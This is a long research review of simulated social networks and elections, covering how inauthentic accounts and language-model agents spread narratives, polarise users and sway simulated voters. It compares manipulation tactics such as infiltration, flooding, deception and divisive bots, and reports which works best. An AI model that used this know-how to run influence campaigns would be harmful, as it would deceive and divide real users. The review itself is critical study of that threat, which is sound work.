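Usman and Williamson's test suggests that a larger group of operators helps a campaign mainly by producing more exposures. If so, a tactic's value depends on how well it gets posts into users' feeds. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared several tactics in SimSoM, a rule-based model in which messages have no wording. The study is a useful baseline for the language-model simulations of 2026.

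### Infiltration, deception and flooding

SimSoM gives each message a quality, which stands for properties such as accuracy, and an appeal, which makes users more likely to share it. Both are numbers between 0 and 1. In each step, an active account either writes a new message or reshares one from its feed, with equal probability. When it reshares, it picks message m with probability

P(m) = (a × e × r) / (sum of a × e × r over all messages in the feed)

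Here a is the message's appeal, e is the number of times accounts the agent follows have shared it, and r is its recency, which falls with age. A message with appeal 0.2 and three such shares is as likely to be chosen as an equally recent one with appeal 0.6 and one share. Each feed holds only 15 messages, so every campaign message in it takes the place of another message.

In a 2023 preprint of the same paper, Truong and colleagues describe the network. They took 10,006 real Twitter accounts, each following about 180 others on average, and added about 500 inauthentic ones. Ordinary accounts usually write messages of high quality and low appeal, while inauthentic accounts write only messages of quality 0. Three settings represent their tactics:

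- infiltration is the probability that any given user follows any given inauthentic account;
- deception is the probability that an inauthentic account's message has the maximum appeal of 1;
- flooding multiplies the engagement of inauthentic messages by up to 64.

Truong and colleagues measured the damage by dividing the average quality of the messages in users' feeds by the same average from a run without inauthentic accounts.

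| Tactic | Quality compared with no campaign |
|---|---|
| Infiltration of 10% | Below 50% |
| Flooding by a factor of 64 | Below 70% |
| Maximum deception | About 70% |
| Flooding and deception | Below 70% |
| Infiltration with either of the others | 40% |
| All three | 30% |

Infiltration did the most damage because it puts messages into feeds they would otherwise never enter, while deception and flooding mainly help a message compete once it is there. But the ranking also depends on the settings. Truong and colleagues tested flooding and deception at 1 percent infiltration, where a user follows about five inauthentic accounts. At 10 percent, a user follows about 50, more than a fifth of the accounts they follow. SimSoM also doesn't account for how hard each tactic is to carry out, and a real operator may find it much easier to post 64 times as often than to win ten times as many followers.

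Networks with hubs were more vulnerable than rewired networks without them. Yet operators did less damage, averaged across the whole network, when they sought hubs as followers than when they gained followers at random. When they sought hubs, their messages competed with one another in the same few feeds and missed most other users. The targeted users were still worse off, which may be enough for a campaign aimed at one group.

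Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) also calls infiltration by far the most effective tactic in a simulation, and adds that swarms can use it to create an illusion of broad agreement. SimSoM cannot test the claim about agreement because its users have no opinions.

### Starting a conversation or joining one

Buitrago López and colleagues compared three scripted workflows for operators in their network of 1,000 agents. In the first, operators release a message chosen in advance. In the other two, they identify the discussion's dominant narrative and either support it or reply to posts that express it. The researchers varied the operators' share of accounts from 4 to 45 percent and ran each setting five times.

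The researchers measured reach as a share of ordinary users. To measure belief, they gave a model each user's persona and the posts that user had read, then asked it how much the user agreed with the narrative.

| Workflow | Reach | Agreement without the campaign | Effect of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a narrative | Low and variable with few operators, above 80% when they ran 30% of accounts | Fell | Few operators slowed the fall, many raised agreement |
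| Support a narrative | Usually above 80% at every operator share | Rose | Small additional rise |
| Counter a narrative | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% operators | Rose | Agreement fell at every operator share |

Buitrago López and colleagues conclude that replying to active discussions was the most effective workflow in their tests. The advantage in reach makes sense, because an active discussion already has an audience. The advantage in persuasion is less certain, because each workflow had a different topic. Operators released a narrative about immigration, supported one about China, Europe and the United States, and countered one about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Supporters of a narrative that is already gaining agreement also have less room to increase that agreement than opponents have to reduce it.

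Their summary measure of belief change has another problem. It compares a user's five answers before and after the campaign using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions. The researchers first normalise the answers, and if they do this in the usual way, by scaling each set to add up to 1, a user who moves from 0.2 to 0.8 on all five answers scores zero. The table relies on average agreement levels, which avoid this problem and also show the direction of change.

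In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) put one campaigning agent among 50 simulated users and directly varied how many of them could see its posts. When nobody could, 10.4 percent of users ended up on the agent's side, compared with 23.4 percent when half could and 42.9 percent when all could. As in SimSoM, access to feeds greatly increased the campaign's effect, although here a single account was enough.

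### Dense networks and rival persuaders

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports 4,400 runs of ten rounds each. The researchers combined follow links from five Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts with 55 policy statements and four language models. One persuader argued for the statement in every run, and in half the runs a second persuader argued against it.

The densest network had 65 percent of all possible follow links, compared with 10 to 26 percent in the other four. The table gives the share of users whose belief in the statement rose by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges cover the four models.

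| | Densest network | Sparser networks |
|---|---|---|
| One persuader | 22–52% | 69–83% |
| Two opposing persuaders | 49–68% | 37–55% |

A lone persuader did worse in the dense network, but when two persuaders opposed each other, the one arguing for the statement did better there. A lone persuader's posts may make up a smaller share of what users see when they follow many accounts, but this would not explain why the result reversed with an opponent. Only one of the networks was dense, so some other feature of it could be responsible. The researchers also set each user's initial belief according to its position in the network, so the effect of density cannot be separated from the effect of initial beliefs.

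With two persuaders, each user saw about 50 posts directly from each side. Over a whole run, these exposures were associated with a shift in belief of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the statement and 0.22 to 0.32 against it. With one persuader, the number of exposures had almost no consistent relation to the next change in belief, even though most users in the sparser networks moved towards the persuader's position. Perhaps users saw too similar a number of its posts for a comparison to show much. All these results are correlations, because the researchers did not assign exposures at random.

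### How many operators it takes

A committed minority is a group whose members keep promoting one position whatever others say. Truong and colleagues note that in older opinion models, such a group can win everyone over once it reaches a critical size. They looked for this threshold among 200 simulated users, language-model agents with stance histories from real Reddit users. A model labelled each post as for, against or unclear.

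On abortion, which most users supported, 5 or 20 opposing agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did, and the effect grew with 80 and 160. He et al. put the lower limit at one campaigning agent for every 20 users, but their own test found no detectable effect with 20 agents, which was one for every 10 users. The threshold in this experiment therefore lay between 9 and 17 percent of all accounts.

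This threshold may partly reflect the number of posts. When 80 agents posted only at every eighth step, they wrote no more posts than 10 agents posting at every step, and their effect nearly disappeared.

With 80 campaigning agents active for 50 rounds, the share of users opposed rose from 7.5 to 20.0 percent on abortion and from 2.0 to 35.2 percent on capitalism, but only from 0 to 0.5 percent on feminism. He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they consider weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. But without campaigning agents, 89.4 percent of users ended in favour of capitalism and 79.5 percent in favour of feminism, which suggests the opposite. The language model's own attitudes might explain the results better, but the experiment did not test this.

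He and colleagues also removed the 80 agents early. Opposition to abortion ended 1 point above the baseline when the agents left at step 10 and 5.5 points above it when they left at step 30. This is weak evidence that opinions persist after a campaign ends. The researchers describe the 5.5-point rise as equivalent to the effect of a campaign that continued to the end, but the full campaign on this topic produced a 12.5-point rise in their main experiment.

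Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found tipping points in how widely agents share a political post. They showed the post to 1,000 agents, all running the small model Mistral 7B, and told each agent how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. A randomly chosen group shared it from the start. On networks with hubs, the post spread to at least half of all agents once this group made up 5.6 to 14.7 percent of the network, depending on the post. On random networks where agents had five contacts on average, the tipping point was between 5.9 and 20.6 percent.

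The post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" needed far less support to spread than the other three. On a sparse network where agents averaged two contacts, it started with 1.6 percent of agents and reached about 73 percent. An agent that saw one of its three contacts share this post had an 82 percent chance of sharing it, compared with at most 23 percent for the others.

These figures do not establish a general critical size for an influence campaign. The initial sharers never argued with anyone, and every agent was instructed to maximise engagement. Agents could not undo a share, so support could only grow. In the workflow that countered a narrative, 4 percent of accounts were enough to reduce agreement.

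### Operator shares in simulations and on Facebook

Campaigning accounts are much more common in most simulations than they are likely to be on a real platform.

| Study | Campaigning accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, main experiment | 80 | 1 in 3.5 |
| Orlando and colleagues, small network | 10 | 1 in 5 |
| IO Factory, main experiments | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| SimSoM | About 500 | 1 in 21 |
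| Buitrago López and colleagues, lowest setting | About 40 | 1 in 25 |
| *Belief Cascades*, one persuader | 1 | 1 in 18 to 1 in 42 |

In a simulated election with one manipulator among 100 agents, the manipulator's influence was diluted. Manipulators can make up an even smaller share of real networks. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 49 networks that Meta had removed. These networks ran 4,101 Facebook accounts, or about one for every 61,000 of the roughly 250 million American adults who used the platform. Even if Meta had missed nine out of ten such accounts, there would have been only one for every 6,100 users.

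These networks still reached about 15 percent of the Facebook users, but their content was a small share of what people saw. Among study participants who came across it in the 41 days before the election, it made up 0.3 percent of political content views on average. In SimSoM at 10 percent infiltration, inauthentic accounts make up more than a fifth of the accounts a user follows, so simulated users encounter the campaign far more often than most of the Facebook users did.

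Effects measured when operators make up a large share of the network may not shrink in proportion to that share. If agents respond only after enough of their contacts agree, a campaign with a thousandth of the operators may have no effect at all.

Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70 percent of the users reached, and Appel and colleagues found that unaffiliated accounts played an important part by resharing those networks' posts. A simulation in which operators can reach most users by themselves does not test whether a campaign can get unaffiliated users to reshare its posts.

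High shares of coordinated accounts are more realistic in small communities. If ten such accounts join a group of 40 people, they make up a fifth of its members, however large the platform is. Small simulated networks can therefore represent a comment thread or a local group better than they represent an electorate.

### What the language model adds

In both rule-based and language-model simulations, access to feeds matters a great deal and hubs can help a campaign spread. In SimSoM, a rule-based model, a message's appeal is a number drawn at random, and users have no political views that could make one subject more persuasive than another. Language-model agents, by contrast, respond to a message's wording and topic. Baumann and Starnini's agents usually needed more support from their contacts to share "Migration must be stopped" than "Migration must be limited".

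The agents also responded to the size of their social circle. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. A model that uses only the percentage of contacts who shared would treat these two situations as the same. People may behave differently. Baumann and Starnini cite research on Twitter in which highly connected users were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention.

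The winner of a simulated contest can also depend on which language model is used to simulate the public. When two persuaders competed in *Belief Cascades*, average beliefs ended close to the answer the model gave with no persona, network or posts in its prompt.

Users can also pass on a persuader's position in their own words. With two persuaders, these relayed messages were in most cases much more weakly associated with belief change than direct posts were. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed message against the statement had about the same association as a direct one. Only 0.18 percent of users' messages stated a reversal, and 12.4 percent softened an earlier view. Because He and colleagues judged stances from posts alone, they may have missed some changes that users did not announce.

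In simpler tasks, the language model adds little once researchers have measured its responses. Baumann and Starnini asked the model 200 times about each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers, then replaced every agent's response with a random draw from the resulting probabilities. This simulation needed less computation and closely matched most of the full runs. It worked because the agents had no memory or persona and saw only the post and those two numbers.

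## Polarization in networks of simulated users

An influence operation can divide people without winning anyone over. IntelEye's agents, for example, posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. If such accounts push two camps equally far in opposite directions, average opinion stays the same, and the directional lift that Olejnik and colleagues calculate would be zero because it compares averages. Detecting this kind of campaign requires a measure of polarization, and researchers use several, which can give conflicting results.

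### What counts as polarization

One measure is spread, usually the variance, which is the average squared distance between users' opinions and the mean. Another is whether opinions form two separate peaks with few people in between. A third looks at ties, and asks whether users mostly follow their own camp. The E–I index compares the number of external links between camps (E) with the number of internal links within them (I):

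E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

It equals −1 when no link crosses between camps, 0 when half of them do, and +1 when all do. Some studies instead report the average distance of opinions from neutral.

Suppose ten users hold opinions from −2 to +2, and there are 20 links between users who lean one way or the other.

| | Two users at each of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Five at −1, five at +1 | All ten at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
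| Variance | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Peaks | None | Two | One |
| Links between camps | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| E–I index | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Average distance from neutral | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

From the first column to the second, the spread halves while two camps form and nearly stop following each other. In the third column, all the simulated users agree, but the last two measures reach their most extreme values.

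### Agents that drift towards agreement

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents for 100 steps. In each step, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. A second model scored the reaction from −2 to +2. All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a hoax, had a known answer, and the agents discussed each topic once as a true claim and once as a false one.

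Opinions started evenly spread, with an average of 0 and a sample standard deviation of 1.49. On false claims, the average fell to −1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.60. On true claims, the average rose to 0.52 and the standard deviation fell to 0.66. Even when all ten agents began as firm believers in the climate hoax, they ended with an average of −1.3.

Agents that reported their opinions repeatedly without talking to anyone also moved towards the accepted answer, so the model itself causes much of the drift. The personas may also have contributed. One was a strong Democrat with a master's degree in sociology who began strongly in favour of whatever theory was under discussion, including the claim that climate change is a hoax. The model may have moved her towards the opinion it associates with such a person.

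Chuang and colleagues then told agents to believe only information that supported their views. The standard deviation started at 1.49 and ended at 1.24 on false claims and 1.52 on true ones. They describe this as fragmentation, but the instruction mostly preserved the differences the agents started with.

### Agents that leave the middle

*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-3.5, but with 1,000 agents and political issues that have no agreed answer. The agents had no age, party or biography, only an opinion from −2 to +2 and their reasons for it. In each round, an agent chose a contact or a stranger to persuade, wrote them a message, and could also drop contacts. Agents then read the messages they had received and revised their opinions.

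Neutral agents made up 40 percent of the population at the start. Their share fell to 22.5 percent on party preference, 5.1 percent on banning abortion and 0.4 percent on gun control, while the rest formed a left and a right camp. By the end, between 48.5 and 88.3 percent of interactions were between agents in the same camp, depending on the issue.

At first the left camp was larger than the right. Piao and colleagues traced this to right-leaning agents contradicting their assigned opinions more often than left-leaning agents did. When they told agents to check their answers for consistency and rewrite them if necessary, the camps became balanced. The split appeared with and without this check, which supports the claim that it doesn't come only from the model's political bias. But the balance between the camps, which is part of what makes the result "human-like", depends on that added instruction.

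### Segregation on a minimal platform

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) studied who follows whom and did not track changes in opinion. They gave 500 GPT-4o-mini agents personas from the American National Election Studies, a large voter survey. Over 10,000 steps, agents could post about news, repost and follow others.

Across five runs, the average E–I index was −0.84, so only about 8 percent of links crossed party lines. Attention was highly concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one user has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

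Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. Yet in their simulation, half of each feed came from accounts the user did not follow, and the software favoured posts with many reposts. One of the six interventions they tested removed the preference for such posts.

| Intervention | Segregation by party | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts, not their most popular | No reduction | Follower Gini fell to 0.51, but partisan users gained influence |
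| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | The most-followed account had 132 followers, down from 203 |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | E–I index rose to −0.74 | Partisan users lost their advantage, but attention became more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Minimal change | Agents followed and reposted more |
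| Hide biographies | Minimal change | Slightly more concentrated attention |

The first row supports their conclusion about segregation, which persisted without the popularity rule, but counts against their conclusion about attention, because removing the rule spread followers much more evenly. The improvement in the fourth row is less certain than it looks, since one of the five runs without any intervention also reached −0.74.

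### Why the results differ

Both studies used GPT-3.5, so the choice of model cannot explain why Chuang and colleagues' agents converged while Piao and colleagues' agents split. The topics probably matter, because a model trained to reject falsehoods can fall back on a factual answer about climate change but not about gun control. The freedom to choose contacts also matters. When Piao and colleagues replaced the network their agents had formed with a random or fixed one, a single camp dominated. Chuang and colleagues' agents met at random, so they could not limit their contacts to agents who agreed with them.

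The posts agents see can also affect how polarized they become. *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2024) describes a simulation in which agents revise their beliefs at the end of each day. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports a rerun in which polarization was much lower when agents were shown opposing views than when they were shown similar ones. Favouring the other party's posts had little effect on Larooij and Törnberg's platform, perhaps because agents there could read a post without following its author.

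Personas may matter most for segregation. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, returned to the same platform and removed from the personas each agent's party, its 2020 vote, and the lists of people and groups it loves or hates. The agents kept their general ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues they cared about. The main results come from ten runs per setting, each with 500 agents and 5,000 steps.

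With full personas, almost no links crossed party lines. As the researchers removed more statements from them, the share of links that did rose towards 21.5 percent, the share found in a study of American state legislators on Twitter. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies, which other agents read, had little effect. The agents' own instructions therefore produced most of the segregation. This weakens the conclusion of the earlier paper Törnberg co-wrote, that segregation stems from how platforms work.

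No version of the personas matched all the human data. When Democratic agents' links came close to the legislators' figure, agents' stated feelings about the parties were already less polarized than those in the voter survey. Legislators are also unusual users, so a match with their links is limited evidence that the shorter personas are more accurate.

Michailidis and colleagues also told half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. Political segregation stayed the same. But as the political statements disappeared, agents increasingly divided over soccer, though never as strongly as over politics. With this model, agents seem to take sides over whatever their personas mention.

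Language models can also exaggerate partisan behavior. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) reports that models link people with similar politics more often than real networks do. Adding personal interests didn't help, because the interests the model invented were typical of each person's politics. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that simulated partisans can also sound more extreme than the people they represent.

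### What divisive accounts add

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, compared networks with and without accounts meant to divide them. They took social networks and users' opinions from Twitter and Reddit datasets, and used GPT-4.1-mini to write posts and update readers' opinions on a scale from −1 to +1. They turned two, four or six existing users into manipulators. Each manipulator moved to the extreme of the side it already favoured, posted at the maximum rate and, in the main setting, kept its opinion fixed.

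Over ten runs per setting, polarization, measured as variance, rose faster and further with manipulators than in the same network without them. The effect grew with the number of manipulators. It was largest when the researchers spread the manipulators across communities on both sides, and smaller when they chose the best-connected users as manipulators. Manipulators whose own opinions could change were much less effective, and the network often drifted back towards its baseline.

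Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also tested defences, including neutral moderators, filters for extreme posts and extra links between users. These reduced the attack's effect on polarization but generally did not restore the baseline. Moderators who argued against the local majority helped during an attack but could increase polarization without one.

Partisan personas cannot explain this result, because the prompts gave agents a topic, the strength of their opinion and a level of stubbornness, but no party or biography. The comparison therefore shows that the manipulators caused the additional division within the simulation. It doesn't show which of their features was responsible, because they became more extreme, more stubborn and more active at the same time. Making every user more active noticeably weakened the manipulators' effect, so their share of all posts probably mattered. A useful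 control would make the same six accounts as active as the manipulators were, without changing their opinions.

The choice of language model may still influence the size of the effect, because polarization grew at different rates with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, although the trends were similar. The variance also includes the manipulators. In a network of 500 users, six accounts at the extremes, three on each side, would add about 0.012 to the variance even if no other user responded.

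In a related test, Piao and colleagues added influencers whose messages reached every agent in a population of 100. Influencers with moderate or radical opinions increased polarization, while neutral ones reduced it by 28.2 percent. But Piao and colleagues define polarization as average distance from neutral, which Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues call extremization and report separately. This measure would also rise if the influencers drew everyone to the same side.

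### Crediting division to a campaign

None of these experiments varies the campaign, the personas and the model together. A researcher could do this by running full and reduced personas, each with and without divisive bots, and repeating all four conditions on a second model. If the bots' effect appeared only with full personas, it would depend on how the researcher had described partisans. If it appeared with only one model, it would be better evidence about that model than about the campaign.

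Simulated opinions drift even without a campaign, so a before-and-after comparison can get even the direction of a campaign's effect wrong. Suppose the standard deviation of opinions falls from 1.49 to 0.90 during a divisive campaign, but falls to 0.60 in the same population without bots. The campaign kept opinions further apart, although it would seem to have brought them together if we compared only the start and end of the campaign run.

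A baseline is less useful when the population is already as divided as the measure allows. With Michailidis and colleagues' full personas, almost no links cross party lines, so divisive bots have almost none to break. A campaign that seems harmless in that network could still increase polarization among agents with less partisan personas.

One baseline run is also too few. The E–I index ranged from −0.89 to −0.74 across Larooij and Törnberg's five unmodified runs, which all used the same platform and settings. A researcher who compared one campaign run with one baseline run could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the bots. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran each condition of an echo-chamber simulation 30 times and found that changing which agents served as hubs also shifted its polarization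 measures. The baseline therefore needs the same hubs as the campaign run, and the result is more convincing if it holds for several choices of hub.

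## Simulated elections with language-model voters

Researchers compare only some simulated elections with official results. In a campaign testbed, they put language-model voters in an invented place, add a manipulator and record how voting intentions change. Because the place is invented, there is no real result to compare. In a population model, they represent a real country or state with simulated voters whose age, sex, race or politics follow census and survey figures. They usually ask each voter for a choice and compare the total with the official result, without simulating a campaign.

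### A mayoral race in Storhampton

In 2024, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, a team led from the Montreal AI research institute Mila, built an early testbed. They started from the Concordia library, in which a central program, the game master, determines what happens when an agent attempts an action. The original Concordia paper, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), already included simulated smartphones. The Mila-led team added an app that connected the agents to a real Mastodon server, where each agent ran its own account.

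The agents live in Storhampton, an invented town of about 2,500 people that has lost many well-paid factory jobs. Bill and Bradley are running for mayor. Bill promises new jobs and tax breaks for local industry, and Bradley promises environmental regulation and larger social programmes. The other agents have randomly generated personality scores and the goal "to have a good day and vote in the election".

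A run covers 24 hours in 48 half-hour rounds. Each voter opens the app in five randomly chosen rounds and has a 15 percent chance of opening it in any round, which makes about 12 visits a day. In every round, the software asks all agents to name the candidate they would vote for and to rate both from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini ran the agents in three conditions:

- **Control.** Nobody receives instructions to manipulate anyone.
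- **Biased voters.** Every voter starts out indifferent to the environment and interested only in secure work.
- **One manipulator.** A voter named Glenn has the goal of winning support for Bill by underhanded means such as misinformation. He has ten scheduled visits instead of five.

| Condition | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Bradley leads at first, then loses his advantage | Similar, with smaller fluctuations |
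| Biased voters | Bill leads from the start | Similar, with smaller fluctuations |
| One manipulator | Bradley's early lead is almost gone after five rounds | Much like the control |

### What single runs can show

Puelma Touzel and colleagues conclude that both voter bias and the malicious agent had strong effects. The bias appeared in the first poll, before the campaign began, so it shows mainly that the model followed its instructions. The evidence for an effect of the malicious agent, Glenn, is weaker, because Bradley also lost his lead in the control run, and at most Glenn made him lose it sooner.

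Even that is uncertain, since the team reports only one run for each condition and population size. With 20 agents, one changed vote moves the result by about five percentage points, so a few voters could account for all of the difference. The lead might have disappeared just as quickly in a second control run. Glenn was also more active than the other voters, so a fairer control would include an equally active supporter of Bill who campaigned honestly.

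The drift in the control run has several possible causes. Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that Bradley's initial lead came from the left-leaning bias of language models and that social interaction then overrode it. But the town's description emphasises lost jobs and poverty, which may have helped Bill, and the voters were instructed to consider how recent events affected their view of each candidate. Polling the same agents without letting them read any posts would help show whether interaction caused the change.

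The team calls the weaker result among 100 agents a "dilution effect" and infers that the number of manipulators must grow with the network to have the same influence. The rules for the follow network make this plausible. Each voter has roughly a one-in-three chance of following any other, whatever the size of the town, so Glenn reaches about a third of the voters directly in both populations. But each of his followers follows about seven accounts in the small population and more than thirty in the large one, so his posts have much more competition there.

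The same results could also come from chance. Glenn's apparent effect occurred only among 20 agents, where votes and ratings fluctuated more at random. Repeated runs would show whether dilution is real, and a run with five manipulators among 100 agents would test whether keeping their share constant restores the effect.

### Later versions of the simulator

The team's 2025 system, *SandboxSocial*, made the town less arbitrary by building personas from the posts of real Reddit users and adding a local newspaper that posts real headlines with images. A language model can rewrite the headlines to favour one candidate, so researchers can study slanted news as well as a manipulative user. Each agent receives a short written impression of each image, suited to its character. In their conference paper, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues warn users not to expect the system to match the real world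 perfectly. They recommend it for developing intuitions and finding situations that deserve further study.

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* addresses the problem of single runs. Its software, SiliSocS, keeps the agents, platform, schedule and measurements separate, so researchers can change one while holding the others fixed. It also records each run's random seed, the number that determines the chance events, so that others can repeat the run.

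The EASE researchers used Storhampton again, but to study engagement without a manipulator. They first limited each active agent to 12 actions per round and saw no meaningful difference between a chronological feed and two recommendation systems. With a limit of 20, agents took 16.9 actions under one recommendation system and 15.6 under the chronological feed. Both figures are implausibly high for a feed of ten posts. When the researchers told agents to reason before acting, activity fell to about two actions, and the differences between feeds narrowed or disappeared. A limit on actions could also hide a campaign's effect in a manipulation study.

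The group has also worked on validation, which tests whether a simulator represents what its users think it does. Mila's page *Maximilian Puelma Touzel* lists a dataset of real behaviour on Bluesky for training and testing agents, and a 2026 position paper against using unvalidated simulators for important decisions. It also lists an October 2026 paper proposing that agents should respond to relevant changes in their situation but not to rewording of the prompt. The researchers tried this standard on two models in a simple cooperation game, and found that adding context affected the models differently.

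The body of research to validate is large. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 found 4,200 results for that year alone.

### How population models choose their voters

In *ElectionSim*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) simulated the 2020 American presidential election in all 50 states and Washington, DC. They began with 171 million tweets from 2020 and kept about one million English-speaking users with more than 30 posts each. Because Twitter profiles rarely give a user's age or politics, they trained classifiers to infer gender, age group, race, ideology and party from the posts.

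Twitter users are not a representative sample of voters, so the team calculated how many of each type every state should have. Gender, age and race came from the Census Bureau, and ideology and party from the 2020 American National Election Studies. These sources give totals for each characteristic, such as the number of young people and the number of Democrats, but not always for combinations such as young Democrats. Zhang and colleagues estimated the combinations with iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts a table until its rows and columns approach the known totals:

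x_ij ← x_ij × v_i / (sum of row i)

x_ij ← x_ij × w_j / (sum of column j)

Here x_ij is the number of people in row i and column j, v_i is the correct total for row i, and w_j is the correct total for column j. The software alternates between the two steps.

Suppose a pool of 100 users contains 40 young Democrats, 20 young Republicans, 20 older Democrats and 20 older Republicans. Of the state's 100 voters, 40 are young and 60 are older, and 48 are Democrats and 52 are Republicans.

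| | Young Democrats | Young Republicans | Older Democrats | Older Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After correcting age | 26.7 | 13.3 | 30 | 30 |
| After correcting party | 22.6 | 16.0 | 25.4 | 36.0 |

The party totals are now correct, but the number of young voters has fallen to 38.6, so the software corrects age again. In ElectionSim, this procedure usually did not fully converge, though 888 of 918 totals came within 5 percent of their targets. The researchers then drew matching users from the pool and had a language model answer poll questions as each of them.

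### How close the simulated results came

Zhang and colleagues compared simulations with and without this weighting. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The error is the average difference between the simulated and actual shares of the two-party vote.

| Method | Correct winners, of 51 | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random users | 26 | 38.3 |
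| Users matched to each state | 43 | 7.8 |
| Matched users with their past posts | 46 | 7.1 |
| The same with about 300,000 voters | 47 | 7.0 |

Matching the users to each state brought most of the improvement. Joe Biden won 25 states and Washington, DC, the same number that the random sample got right, so the unweighted voters probably chose him everywhere. The weights also included much of the information needed to predict the result, because party very strongly predicts an American's vote and the party figures came from a survey about the same election, with interviews that continued until January 2021.

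Calling 47 of 51 contests correctly is also a small improvement on repeating the 2016 map, which would have got 46 right because only five states changed parties between 2016 and 2020.

*General Decision Models* (2026) compares two ElectionSim runs for the 2024 election, one using GPT-4o-mini and the other using a model trained specifically to make decisions. GPT-4o-mini got 46 contests right with an average vote-share error of 3.1 points, while the decision model got 47 right with an error of 6.5 points. Counts of correct states are therefore a poor way to compare simulators, but researchers still use them. *SocioVerse* (2025), which draws on a pool of 10 million real users, reports the share of states it predicts correctly.

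*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used less political information about its voters, who had eight attributes, including occupation and religion, but no party or ideology. It simulated 1,000 voters in each of the seven swing states of 2024 and gave them a short briefing on the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. Donald Trump won all seven states in the real election and six in the simulation, where Kamala Harris led by 0.17 points in Nevada. However, the briefing also included likely reactions to the policies, for instance that voters unhappy with the economy would probably find Trump's promise appealing.

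*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) simulated six South Korean elections between 2017 and 2025, with 5,000 voters in each. Kang sampled voters from census records, assigned their political orientation from survey data and adjusted the totals to match long-term polling. The simulation produced the correct winner in all three presidential elections. However, its smallest error, 2.1 points for the 2022 race, was larger than the winner's 0.73-point margin.

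### Whether the model already knows the result

If a language model was trained after an election, its training data probably includes the result. The model can then produce a realistic result by recalling the outcome instead of working out how each voter would decide, which researchers call leakage.

Zhang and colleagues removed all posts from November 2020 onwards, so no simulated voter's history could reveal the winner. This didn't remove what the model had learned about the election in training. They suspect that this knowledge helped GPT-4o-mini, because its error in 15 battleground states rose from 5.2 to 5.6 points when they added the older posts. The difference is too small to be strong evidence, and the posts may have just distracted the model.

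A more direct check is to ask the model about the election without giving it any voter profiles. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) does this for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, measuring how close the model's prior knowledge was to the official result. It also reconstructs the vote from the profiles of survey panel members, and with GPT-4o models the error was in the range of late pre-election polls. If a model can already give accurate vote shares without profiles, an accurate simulation is little evidence that the simulated voters behave realistically.

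Zhou and colleagues avoided much of the risk that the model's training data included the result by simulating the 2024 election with a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max from April of that year. Kang kept South Korea's 2022 local elections out of the data used to train a correction for the models' biases. This tests the correction, but all four language models were released after 2022, and their own training data may have included the results.

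Researchers who know who won can also leak the result into the simulation by keeping the model or prompt that comes closest to it. Publishing the simulated result and all settings before election day would prevent both kinds of leakage.

### The partisan lean of simulated voters

Language models often favour one political side when they play voters. In Kang's early tests, 97 percent of politically moderate agents voted for progressive candidates. Kang then added information about the parties, described moderates as equally likely to support either camp, and told the model not to answer from an AI's perspective. The progressive share fell to 59 percent, and the overall error fell from 36.8 to 7.1 points. But describing moderates as evenly divided gives the model part of the result that the simulation should produce.

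Models don't all lean the same way politically. For South Korea's 2025 presidential election, Alibaba's Qwen3 overestimated the progressive side by 11.8 points, while EXAONE, a Korean model, erred by 17.2 points in favour of conservatives.

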